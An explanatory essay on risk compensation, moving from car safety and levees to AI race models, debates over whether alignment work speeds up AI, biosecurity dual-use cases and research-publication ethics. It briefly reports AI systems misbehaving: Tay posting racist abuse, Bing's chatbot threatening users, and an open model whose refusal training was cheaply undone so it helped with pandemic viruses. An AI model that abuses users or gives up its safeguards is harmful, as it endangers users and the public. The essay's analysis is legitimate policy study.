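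People still quote Peltzman's conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", which opens the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter in a book on the UCLA school of economics. But his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) made a more modest claim about behaviour, finding the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

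The public health researcher Leon Robertson was an early critic of Peltzman's work. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), he pointed out that Peltzman relied on trends in published death totals. With that method, anything else that raised deaths in the same years but wasn't in the equations, such as the 1960s boom in motorcycling, looks like reckless driving caused by the rules.

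Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, then compared individual vehicles, using data on 236,000 that were in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and allowing for each one's type and age. Cars that met the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more.

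He estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths. About 188,000 people died on American roads in those four years, so without the standards the total would have been roughly 20% higher. That is very close to the engineers' figure, which implies that riskier driving did not offset much of the benefit. The comparison has its own weakness, since people who buy newer cars may drive differently from people who keep old ones.

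Economists who returned to Peltzman's kind of data also disagreed with him. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the direct effects of the equipment appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used differences in seat belt use between American states to study the effects of belts. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly.

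Anti-lock brakes are the best-known case in which riskier behavior apparently offset all of a safety gain. In the 1980s researchers followed a fleet of Munich taxis, some with the brakes and some without. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers braked harder. Unlike a padded dashboard, the brakes change how a car handles every day, so drivers learn what risks they can take without crashing.

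Studies of cars therefore usually find partial compensation, and it is often too small to detect. Peltzman's complete offset did not hold as a general result in better data, but the taxi case shows that it can happen when people can feel and exploit the protection.

### Building behind flood walls

A driver can respond to a safety measure the same day by speeding up, but a town may spend decades filling the land behind a levee, a bank built to hold back a river. The geographer Gilbert White studied this in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), where he wrote that floods are "acts of God" but flood losses are largely "acts of man". In 1958 he and his colleagues reported that building on flood plains had continued in 17 American urban areas despite two decades of heavy federal spending on flood control. Researchers now use the term "levee effect" for the growth that a levee encourages.

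The effect of levees on risk-taking is hard to measure because towns build them where they already expect to grow. A fair test has to compare the protected land with similar land nearby. Ding and colleagues attempted this for the United States in a 2023 paper in *Nature Sustainability*. They found that after a levee was built, urban growth on the land behind it accelerated roughly twice as much as growth in the surrounding counties.

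That response is substantial, but far below the break-even point for a strong levee. Suppose a river floods a town once every ten years on average and does £10 million of damage each time, or £1 million a year. A levee that stops every flood except the once-in-a-century one cuts the average to £100,000 a year, so *d* is 0.9. The town would have to grow tenfold before average losses were as high as before.

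However, average losses can fall while each flood becomes more damaging. If the town grows fivefold, it loses £500,000 a year on average, half as much as before the levee. But it goes decades without a flood and then loses £50 million at once. A town that could recover from ten small floods may not recover from one that large, particularly if nobody there remembers what to do.

Evidence from Bangladesh suggests that people become more vulnerable to floods when they forget how to deal with them. A levee from the 1960s protects only some of the land along the Jamuna River, so people who live close together have very different levels of protection. Ferdous and colleagues reported in 2020 that death rates in the 2017 flood were lower in the less protected areas, where residents had more practice with floods. However, one flood is a small sample, and the areas may differ in other ways.

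Levees are sometimes built to allow new development. The planning scholar Raymond Burby reported in 2006 that when the US Army Corps of Engineers justified New Orleans's hurricane levees in the 1960s, 79% of the benefits it claimed came from future development on land the levees would protect. As with Henderson's driver, people gained something from the extra exposure, in this case homes and businesses near the city. When the levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, taxpayers who had never lived there paid for part of the rebuilding. A levee can also send water onto other people's land, because a river that can't spread over one bank rises higher against the other.

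### Developers who turn safety into speed

Several models apply the same reasoning to AI, but add that competition gives developers a further reason to offset any gain in safety by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* opens with the puzzle of how researchers could discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer and tell every company and government about it, yet the systems that companies release several years later could be as risky as ever.

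*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models competing developers who each choose how capable a system to build. A more capable system is more likely to beat its rivals but also more likely to cause a disaster. A safety discovery makes a system of any given capability safer, so a developer that had been holding back can build a more capable one at the old level of risk. If it doesn't, a competitor may. In some cases, competition increases capability so much that the risk of disaster is no lower than before the discovery.

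Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write the trade-off as an equation:

**safety = A × Xᵅ × p⁻ᶿ**

*A* is knowledge of how to make systems safe, *X* is the amount of computing power and other resources devoted to safety, and *p* is performance. The exponent α determines how much adding resources improves safety. If θ is above zero, a better-performing system needs more resources to be equally safe, which Jensen and his co-authors call a safety tax. With θ at 0.5, a developer that doubles performance without devoting more resources to safety loses 29% of its safety. A discovery that raises *A* by 41% would let the developer double performance and be as safe as before.

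Cheaper computing power has a similar problem, because developers can use it to improve performance as well as safety. Jensen and colleagues found that even subsidies aimed at safety-conscious developers don't reliably make the outcome safer.

Competition doesn't always work against safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe. Because the customers would be hurt in a crash, a developer can win them by being careful. The race models fit best when the harm would fall mainly on people who aren't customers.

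They also assume that developers have room to go faster. Some may already operate at what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where further improvement is prohibitively expensive. These developers can't respond to a safety discovery by speeding up, so any such discovery reduces the risk. Oddly, this means small safety discoveries help most when developers are reckless, because cautious developers can still speed up. A discovery can also push the boundary outwards, which would let even developers at the boundary offset some of the added safety by going faster.

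In this model, the discovery's whole benefit can be lost, but total risk rises only if the discovery works equally well at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation describes those assumptions as quite restrictive and the result as "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

### When total risk rises

Total risk rises more easily in a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022). Two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms each state by 1 unit. Losing the race harms a state by less than that, and the draft calls this harm enmity, because a state minds losing more when it hates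 or fears the winner.

With the draft's illustrative values, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Each state has a 25% chance per round of learning enough to move up a level, and the highest level carries no danger. The following table shows the chance that a race between two evenly matched states ends in disaster under these assumptions.

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most capable version | Overall risk if losing costs 0.3 | Overall risk if losing costs 0.6 |
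|---|---|---|
| 36% | 9% | 9% |
| 22% | 9% | 23% |
| 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

When enmity is low, reducing the danger of the most capable version from 22% to 19% more than doubles the overall risk. At 22%, both states consider that version too dangerous and use the weaker one. At 19%, each would gain by switching if the other held back, so both switch, although both would be better off if neither did. Researchers would then have to cut the danger to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at 22%.

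With high enmity, the states already use the most capable version at 22%, so the same improvement lowers the overall risk from 23% to 20%. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between mild rivals than between bitter ones. Enmity itself still either raises the risk or makes no difference in this model. Bitter rivals benefit from small improvements only because they have already given up their restraint.

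The result depends partly on the small number of choices. A state that must pick between two versions of a weapon can change its choice sharply after a slight improvement, while one that could adjust in small steps might not. Some real decisions do involve such a sharp change. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons because they fear terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might persuade a government to start using these weapons while they are still dangerous.

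They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it over the dangerous one. The table also shows that waiting can do harm. If rivals have already deployed the dangerous version, keeping the results secret leaves people exposed for longer to a risk that the research could have reduced. Researchers would need to know whether this had happened, and governments rarely publish how close they are to deploying a weapon.

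Other models look at how much risk competitors accept in the first place. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. UChicago Harris' *New research finds competition can make race artificial general intelligence less safe* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which companies divide resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their finding that splitting an industry's resources among more companies moves those resources towards speed.

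The same paper summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that comes closer to risk compensation. Two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Lowering the risk could therefore restart a race that the companies had stopped out of fear.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. This supports the assumption that competition makes people accept more risk. To test risk compensation, an experimenter would make the unsafe option somewhat safer partway through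 and count how many more people chose it.

### Nielsen's argument about alignment

Nielsen makes a broader objection to AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. He thinks alignment makes AI easier to sell, which attracts investment and brings dangerous capabilities sooner. This can happen even if no developer decides to take more risk.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He compares it to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random. Similarly, few companies would want a chatbot like Microsoft's Tay, which learned to post racist abuse soon after its release in 2016. Nielsen thinks that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, AI would still be a minor news story.

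His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT's success helped start a race among very well-funded companies.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that alignment would not remove the main danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If he is right, faster progress would still matter even if alignment succeeded. He thinks the power ASI would give to anyone who used it is a deeper problem than whether it would escape human control, which is the focus of much of the debate. A system with enough knowledge of biology to design new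 treatments could also help design a plague.

Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo that training. Nielsen cites work by Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars modifying an openly available model so that it gave much more help with pandemic viruses. Armies and companies may also build less restricted versions for their own uses. On this view, alignment is like the equipment in the invented town. It protects against accidents with the system itself, but the resulting growth in AI increases a danger it does little to prevent.

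By February 2026, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen was calling most technical alignment "market-supplied safety", which companies provide because it also serves their business. He sees a loop in which more alignment researchers speed up the adoption of AI, which pays for more of them. Protection outside the companies, such as safer buildings or better public institutions, is slower, more expensive and less profitable.

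His view became firmer over time. In 2023 he was "genuinely torn" about whether safety-minded people should do practical alignment work, because it might also be the only way to learn how to build safe systems. Two years later he wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably raised the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

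Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that alignment is the central aim if a single superintelligence will dominate the world, since everything would then depend on its goals. Nielsen replied that he wasn't denying the need for alignment. He considers it one part of making AI safe, and one that companies will always fund well. He also suspects that alignment work has brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that there will be only one, though he admits that the issue is complicated.

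The claim that companies will fund alignment anyway is a problem for Nielsen's argument. If someone else would take an alignment researcher's job, declining it barely slows AI down. That is a good reason to work on something more neglected, but it also means that accepting the job does little harm. The charge of making things worse is stronger against people who developed a technique before companies wanted it, as the inventors of RLHF did.

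He concludes in favour of most defensive technology. He asks people to consider whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds protection elsewhere in society, and thinks building protection is "nearly always" the better contribution. But he worries that defensive work will increasingly depend on AI, so the people doing it will strengthen those same companies by paying for their products.

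### Christiano's defence of his work

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, answered the charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks researchers can make little progress on harder alignment problems until the basic methods work. For example, people can't always tell whether an AI's answer is correct, so later methods may use other AI systems to help them judge. Researchers needed a working system of human feedback before they could test such methods. He also argues that researchers learn more from building a simple system and watching it fail than from predicting the failures on paper.

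He accepts that RLHF sped up AI, but thinks the effect was small. He says companies could have trained a chatbot to imitate good conversations written by people, which works nearly as well, and would have developed RLHF themselves once they needed it. His "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

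Christiano also doubts that making AI less useful is a sensible way to delay it. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax system in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against taxation. If people underestimated AI for longer, they might later invest in it more suddenly, leaving less time to study powerful systems before they became dangerous. He thinks this would cancel much of the delay's benefit.

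The strongest reply came in the comments from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's effect to its free, simple chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3.

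Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought that increase could bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had done so by one to four weeks. Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go to the most dangerous research and to draw Google and Microsoft into a race. Both figures were guesses, and RLHF accounts for only part of either.

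Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted some users in February 2023. Habryka cited an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Neither could settle the question without knowing how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

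Another objection in the comments was that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. He answered that doing something sooner is a real effect, and that its costs have to be weighed against its benefits. That is right, but doing it sooner affects both the benefits and the costs. If his work brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward a year of safety research that depended on it, as well as whatever extra investment followed. Nielsen wrote in 2023 that Christiano was only partially facing up to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems, and in 2026 he still found the essay unconvincing.

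They disagree largely about what people would have done with the extra time. Christiano thought a week's delay in 2018 was worth little, when few people were working to reduce the risks of AI. A week is worth more when thousands of people are strengthening defences or negotiating rules, so the same acceleration would do more harm today than in 2018.

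## Telling in advance whether research helps defenders or attackers

A funder who wants to reject harmful defensive projects has to recognise them before anyone knows their effects. In January 2024 Nielsen argued that the label "defensive" may be too unstable for this. He had met well-informed people who disagreed about whether brain-computer interfaces were defensive or offensive, and each side thought the answer was obvious. The devices might improve human thinking enough for people to compete with very capable AI, but they might also let companies and governments influence or even dominate their users.

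Nielsen thinks vaccines reduce risk overall, but even they could help an attacker, because a state that planned to spread a disease would want to protect its own people first. He mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox, relying on their own immunity. Opinions differ more widely on geoengineering. Many people see it as a possible defence against climate change, but Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of it that would let "random individuals" alter the climate drastically. The climate scientist Alan Robock has identified other risks, including disruption of the Indian monsoon, which would threaten the food supply of a large share of the world's people.

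Opinions about which technologies are defensive also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would call it defensive today, and he wonders whether people classify technologies according to the danger they hear most about. He accepts that existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are often easy to classify. Funders of early research have to judge the long-run effects of new technologies, which is harder.

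The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* adds that a defence can help in one conflict and do harm in another. In its hypothetical example, a country builds impenetrable walls against two neighbours. One neighbour has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear by containing the disease. Few real walls would stop an epidemic, and the essay concedes that the problem may disappear if people can still cross. But an assessor who considered only the risk of invasion would have missed the danger.

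### Protecting whatever already exists

The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* defines defensive technologies more systematically, as those that preserve the status quo, and sorts them into three classes. Securing technologies, such as encryption and fire-resistant bricks, keep a system working as intended. Assuring technologies, such as pandemic forecasting, reduce uncertainty about what is coming so that people can act in time. Insuring technologies, such as sprinklers, airbags and insurance, help people recover.

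One objection to the definition is that the status quo may not deserve protection. A method of forecasting unrest could help a regime crush an uprising. The essay's main example is research that makes AI models harder to trick into breaking their rules. This research protects the public from people who want to misuse a model, but a dictator could use the same robust models to monitor what his subjects read and censor their opinions. His subjects would have no way to subvert the models.

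The definition is too broad in one respect, because smallpox killed people for centuries and the vaccine that ended it overturned the status quo. The objection is also much weaker for technologies that protect people's bodies. An air filter in a dictatorship protects the dissidents as well as the dictator, though it does nothing to free them. The objection is strongest for tools that protect a system against the people who live under it, and a funder can often identify these by asking who would use the defence against whom.

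*Beyond Defensive Technology* still treats most defensive technologies as beneficial, because people agree on many of the things worth protecting. It also describes cases where releasing one may be worthwhile even though malicious people could use it, such as when it might protect many people while thieves could harm relatively few, or when its makers might be very good at choosing whom to trust with it.

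### Why biology tends to favour attackers

Biology is a good test of Nielsen's doubt because many popular examples of defensive technology come from it. In 2025 Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published an analysis of the offence-defence balance in biology. Moulange reports that they found five asymmetries, four of which favour attackers. Stephen Turner's summary of the analysis, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), lists the same five.

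| Asymmetry | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | A pathogen copies itself | People have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine |
| Cost | A small quantity may be enough | Protecting everyone may take billions of doses |
| Number of threats | They need only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens | They have to prepare for all of them, and for engineered ones |
| Cost of one failure | They can try again until someone catches or deters them | Missing one pandemic could be catastrophic |
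| Knowledge and materials | They work in secret with fewer resources | They have more money and better laboratories, and can mostly work openly |

Defenders have the advantage only in the last row, and Turner notes that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain.

The asymmetries are largest when the defence is a vaccine or a drug. They matter much less for an air filter, which is already in place when an outbreak begins and doesn't have to be designed for a particular pathogen. Turner therefore recommends defences that work against many threats at once, including air and surface disinfection. Attackers also take a risk each time they try again, because each attempt gives the police another chance to find them. So a general claim that biology favours attackers doesn't settle whether a particular defensive project is worthwhile.

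Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology changes the balance much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, he points out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in the frequency or damage of biological attacks. This is some evidence that few people want to carry out such attacks, a factor the RAND asymmetries don't measure. But sequencing reads DNA rather than making it, so cheaper sequencing also helps doctors identify diseases. And serious attacks are so rare that a change in their frequency would be hard to detect. If the rate doubled from one every 20 years to one every ten, there would still be a 37% chance of a decade without any.

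### Tools that help both sides equally

Bostrom called an advance neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally. Moulange thinks neutral tools aren't good enough in biology. His example is protein design, which uses computers to invent proteins that don't exist in nature. The same methods can help researchers design a medicine or help someone make a disease worse. If a tool helps both equally, the attacker still benefits from all the other asymmetries.

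Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups can afford a biological attack and each has a 1% chance of attempting one in any year. A new tool halves the cost of attacking, so 40 groups can now afford it. The tool also halves the cost of defending, so the government buys twice as much protection with the same budget, which halves the deaths from each attack. The offence-defence balance hasn't changed, but attacks are four times as frequent and half as deadly, so the expected number of deaths has doubled.

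As with risk compensation, halving the harm from each attack offsets at most a doubling in the number of attacks. If the cheaper attack had attracted only five extra groups, the tool would have reduced expected deaths by a quarter. The effect of a neutral tool therefore depends on how many people would attack if it were slightly cheaper, and nobody has a reliable count of them.

A tool that speeds up one task equally for both sides can also help one side more overall. Suppose an attacker needs 100 days, 80 of them for design, and a vaccine maker needs 300 days, 30 of them for design. A program that halves everyone's design time cuts the attacker's total time by 40% and the vaccine maker's by 5%. A researcher who tested the program only on design tasks would conclude that it favoured neither side.

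### When biodefence itself became the danger

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores belonged to a strain that laboratories used to test anthrax vaccines, so investigators looked for suspects among scientists who worked on biodefence.

The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong man, former army researcher Steven Hatfill, for the 2001 anthrax attacks. He sued the government and received a settlement worth $5.8 million in 2008. By then the FBI had turned to Bruce Ivins, who developed anthrax vaccines at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. It suggested that his motive was to revive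 his vaccine programme, which was in trouble.

No court tested that conclusion, and some of Ivins's colleagues rejected it. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask he was responsible for, but that science alone could not establish their origin. If the Justice Department was right, a defensive programme gave the attacker his material, skill and perhaps motive. After the letters, the United States greatly expanded biodefence research, which also increased the number of people with access to dangerous pathogens.

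The bird flu experiments of 2011 raised a different worry, because the researchers' intentions were not in question. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year.

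The researchers argued that some experts had doubted whether H5N1 could ever spread this way, and that governments needed to know. They also expected health officials to use the findings to recognise dangerous strains in birds and choose which vaccines to prepare. Critics replied that officials tested too few birds, too slowly, to use such a warning, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

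The two sides also disagreed widely about the chance of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this kind of work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier, allowing for his own laboratory's precautions, calculated that the risk was practically zero. A funder could therefore get almost any answer by choosing which specialists to consult.

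In 2021, the US Agency for International Development announced DEEP VZN, a programme to look for dangerous viruses in nature, with a budget of about $125 million over five years. Scientists would sample wild animals in up to 12 countries, expecting to find thousands of unknown viruses, and work out which could infect people. Supporters hoped this would let countries prepare vaccines and reduce contact with the riskiest animals. An earlier programme, PREDICT, had found about a thousand new viruses and trained local laboratory staff.

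Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a public ranking of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would also help anyone who wanted to start one. Collectors might also catch a virus in the field. Some virologists doubted the benefit, since a catalogue of thousands of viruses does little to predict which will cause the next outbreak. They thought the money would be better spent on monitoring people in places where animal diseases often spread. The agency ended DEEP VZN in 2023, years early, and the medical journal *The BMJ* reported that government officials had worried about its safety.

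None of these programmes would have looked like an obvious mistake to an official reading the proposals, which were for a vaccine laboratory, a study of how influenza spreads and an early warning system.

### American rules on risky research

The US government has repeatedly changed its approach to such experiments. In 2014 it paused funding for work that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of individual projects. In 2024 it issued a broader policy under which researchers and their institutions would identify worrying experiments and the funding agencies would decide what to do about them.

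In May 2025, the same week the policy took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for it in the United States until new rules were ready. *Nature* reported that summer that the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of studies. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for revising or replacing the policy.

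The order defines dangerous research partly by its results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and by whether those results could seriously harm society. An agency therefore has to predict what an experiment will produce and how much harm could follow. The specialists on bird flu disagreed about both questions.

### When publication helps defenders more

Much of the danger in the bird flu and virus-hunting cases came from sharing the findings. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains how to compare a publication's help to attackers with its help to defenders. The framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a paper that helps attackers more may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

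Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what attackers would know without publication. Publishing a paper makes little difference to a state whose excellent scientists could make the discovery themselves, or to someone who couldn't understand or apply the paper. It most helps attackers in between, who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone".

Researchers can change who is in that zone by choosing what to release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, while a finished tool may help people with little skill. Researchers can also publish their defensive tools and share some other results only with a trusted group.

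How much research helps defenders depends mainly on whether they can act on it and how easily they can spread the remedy. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user. Biological threats can be harder to remedy, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine decades after its discovery. They also describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The remedy was to replace the locks in each building separately.

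Nuclear research is an extreme case of research that helps attackers more than defenders. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities. It would not have helped either country protect its own cities, because centrifuge plans do not help anyone build shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing a significant fraction of AI research will do more harm than good to security, because much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits that are hard to change. They describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice to trick his company over the telephone, and people can't simply stop recognising one another by voice.

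Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should set aside the argument that someone else will soon publish the same result, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every laboratory could justify publishing by saying that another was about to. The argument may still be true, and it matters when judging how much difference one paper made.

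Their framework gives a fairly cautious answer for the bird flu papers. Few amateurs could have repeated the work and some states could have done it unaided, so the concern was about capable groups in between. The benefit depended on whether officials could find the warning signs in birds quickly enough to act. The case for publishing in full would have been stronger if those officials had asked for the details and shown that they could use them. A journal could also have sent the details only to those officials, as the advisory board first proposed, but the governments involved had no working system for deciding who should receive them.

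### The most optimistic person decides

Careful judgement by each researcher may not be enough when any one of them can release the information. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of the scientists think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

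The scientists all want what is best for the world, and none need be biased. Each estimates the value of publishing and makes some random error. If the true value is negative, the more people there are who can act, the more likely it is that at least one overestimates it enough to go ahead. When each person has a probability *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is

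**1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ**

Bostrom and his co-authors consider an action with a true value of −1. People's estimates of that value have errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so each person has a 16% chance of thinking that the action would do good.

| People able to act alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

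The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. Scientists who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional scientist adds less risk. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision and accept the group's view, though discussion may itself spread the dangerous information. They could also set a higher standard for acting. In another version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, each person in a group of four should act only if her estimate is above 1, rather than above zero, because if the other three hold back, her estimate is probably too high.

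In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits for hunting. Many others could have done the same, but his decision alone was enough to give the country one of its worst pests.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Suppose four reviewers each have a veto over a defensive project whose true value is +1. With the same errors as before, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them wrongly rejects it. A government that responded to the bird flu papers by giving every agency a veto could lose half its good projects. A vote or an average of the reviewers' estimates avoids leaving the decision to the most optimistic or most pessimistic person.

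### Questions for funders

Funders who take the selective view need a way to examine projects. Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, described a practical method in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, an interview first published in 2023. IARPA funds ambitious research for American intelligence agencies.

IARPA already used the Heilmeier questions, a standard list covering what a project is trying to do, what is new about it, what it will cost and how anyone will know whether it has worked. Matheny noticed that the list left out how competitors would respond, so he added questions about how soon a rival state or terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, and whether its makers would regret developing it if somebody leaked, stole or copied it. He also asked program managers how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the work, whether defences could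 be developed before the technology or alongside it, and whether a different design would be harder to copy. The managers also had to say which "red team", a group that plays the part of an adversary, could help answer these questions.

He thinks governments overestimate their ability to keep secrets, and suggests assuming at least a 10% chance that someone will steal a classified technology. Suppose a project does 100 units of good if it stays secret and 500 units of harm if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of theft, its expected value is 90 minus 50, or 40. The expected value falls to zero when the chance of theft is one in six, so an official who is slightly too confident in security could approve a project with negative expected value.

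Secrecy also excludes many of the researchers best able to solve a problem, because they work at universities and have no security clearance. Matheny says he sometimes expected secrecy to be a much better choice than openness, then found that it offered little benefit and would have made the problem impossible to solve.

Matheny's questions suit the middle step of Moulange's approach, in which a funder who has chosen an important area looks for technologies that favour defenders. Answering them would not show whether a harmless tool will go unused, which is why Moulange puts so much weight on his last step, making sure that defenders can use the results.

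### Attribution and protein design

Attribution means working out who made an organism. Researchers examine its DNA for signs of engineering and compare these with the habits of known laboratories. Moulange considers this work clearly defensive. Attackers who expect investigators to trace the disease to them may decide not to release it, and Moulange believes the tools give attackers no advantage.

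Protein design is neutral in his account. It has great medical value, and its pioneers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The table below applies Matheny's questions to both technologies. The answers are rough and would depend on the project.

| Question | Attribution of engineered organisms | Protein design |
|---|---|---|
| Could others turn it into a weapon? | Not directly | A capable state could probably misuse it; a small group would still need laboratory skill |
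| Would its makers regret a leak? | Perhaps, if attackers learned how to avoid suspicion | Perhaps, though much of the knowledge is already public |
| Could foreign governments misread it? | Yes, if it required a collection of dangerous organisms | Yes, especially if a military laboratory did it in secret |
| Could defences come first or alongside? | It is itself a defence | Yes, including DNA screening and vaccine factories |
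| Could its makers limit copying? | Yes, by keeping the tool in trusted laboratories | Only partly, by restricting the most capable models |
| What should a red team attempt? | To make it blame the wrong laboratory | To find out, under secure conditions, how far it helps an attacker |

Attribution does much better, though not as well as Moulange claims. If everyone could use an attribution tool, an attacker could check whether it recognised his work. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this problem with Grover, an AI system that could both write fake news and detect it. Filtering Grover's articles with its own detector left the ones that were harder to detect. Restricting access to an attribution tool would reduce the danger but also make it harder for other countries to check an accusation.

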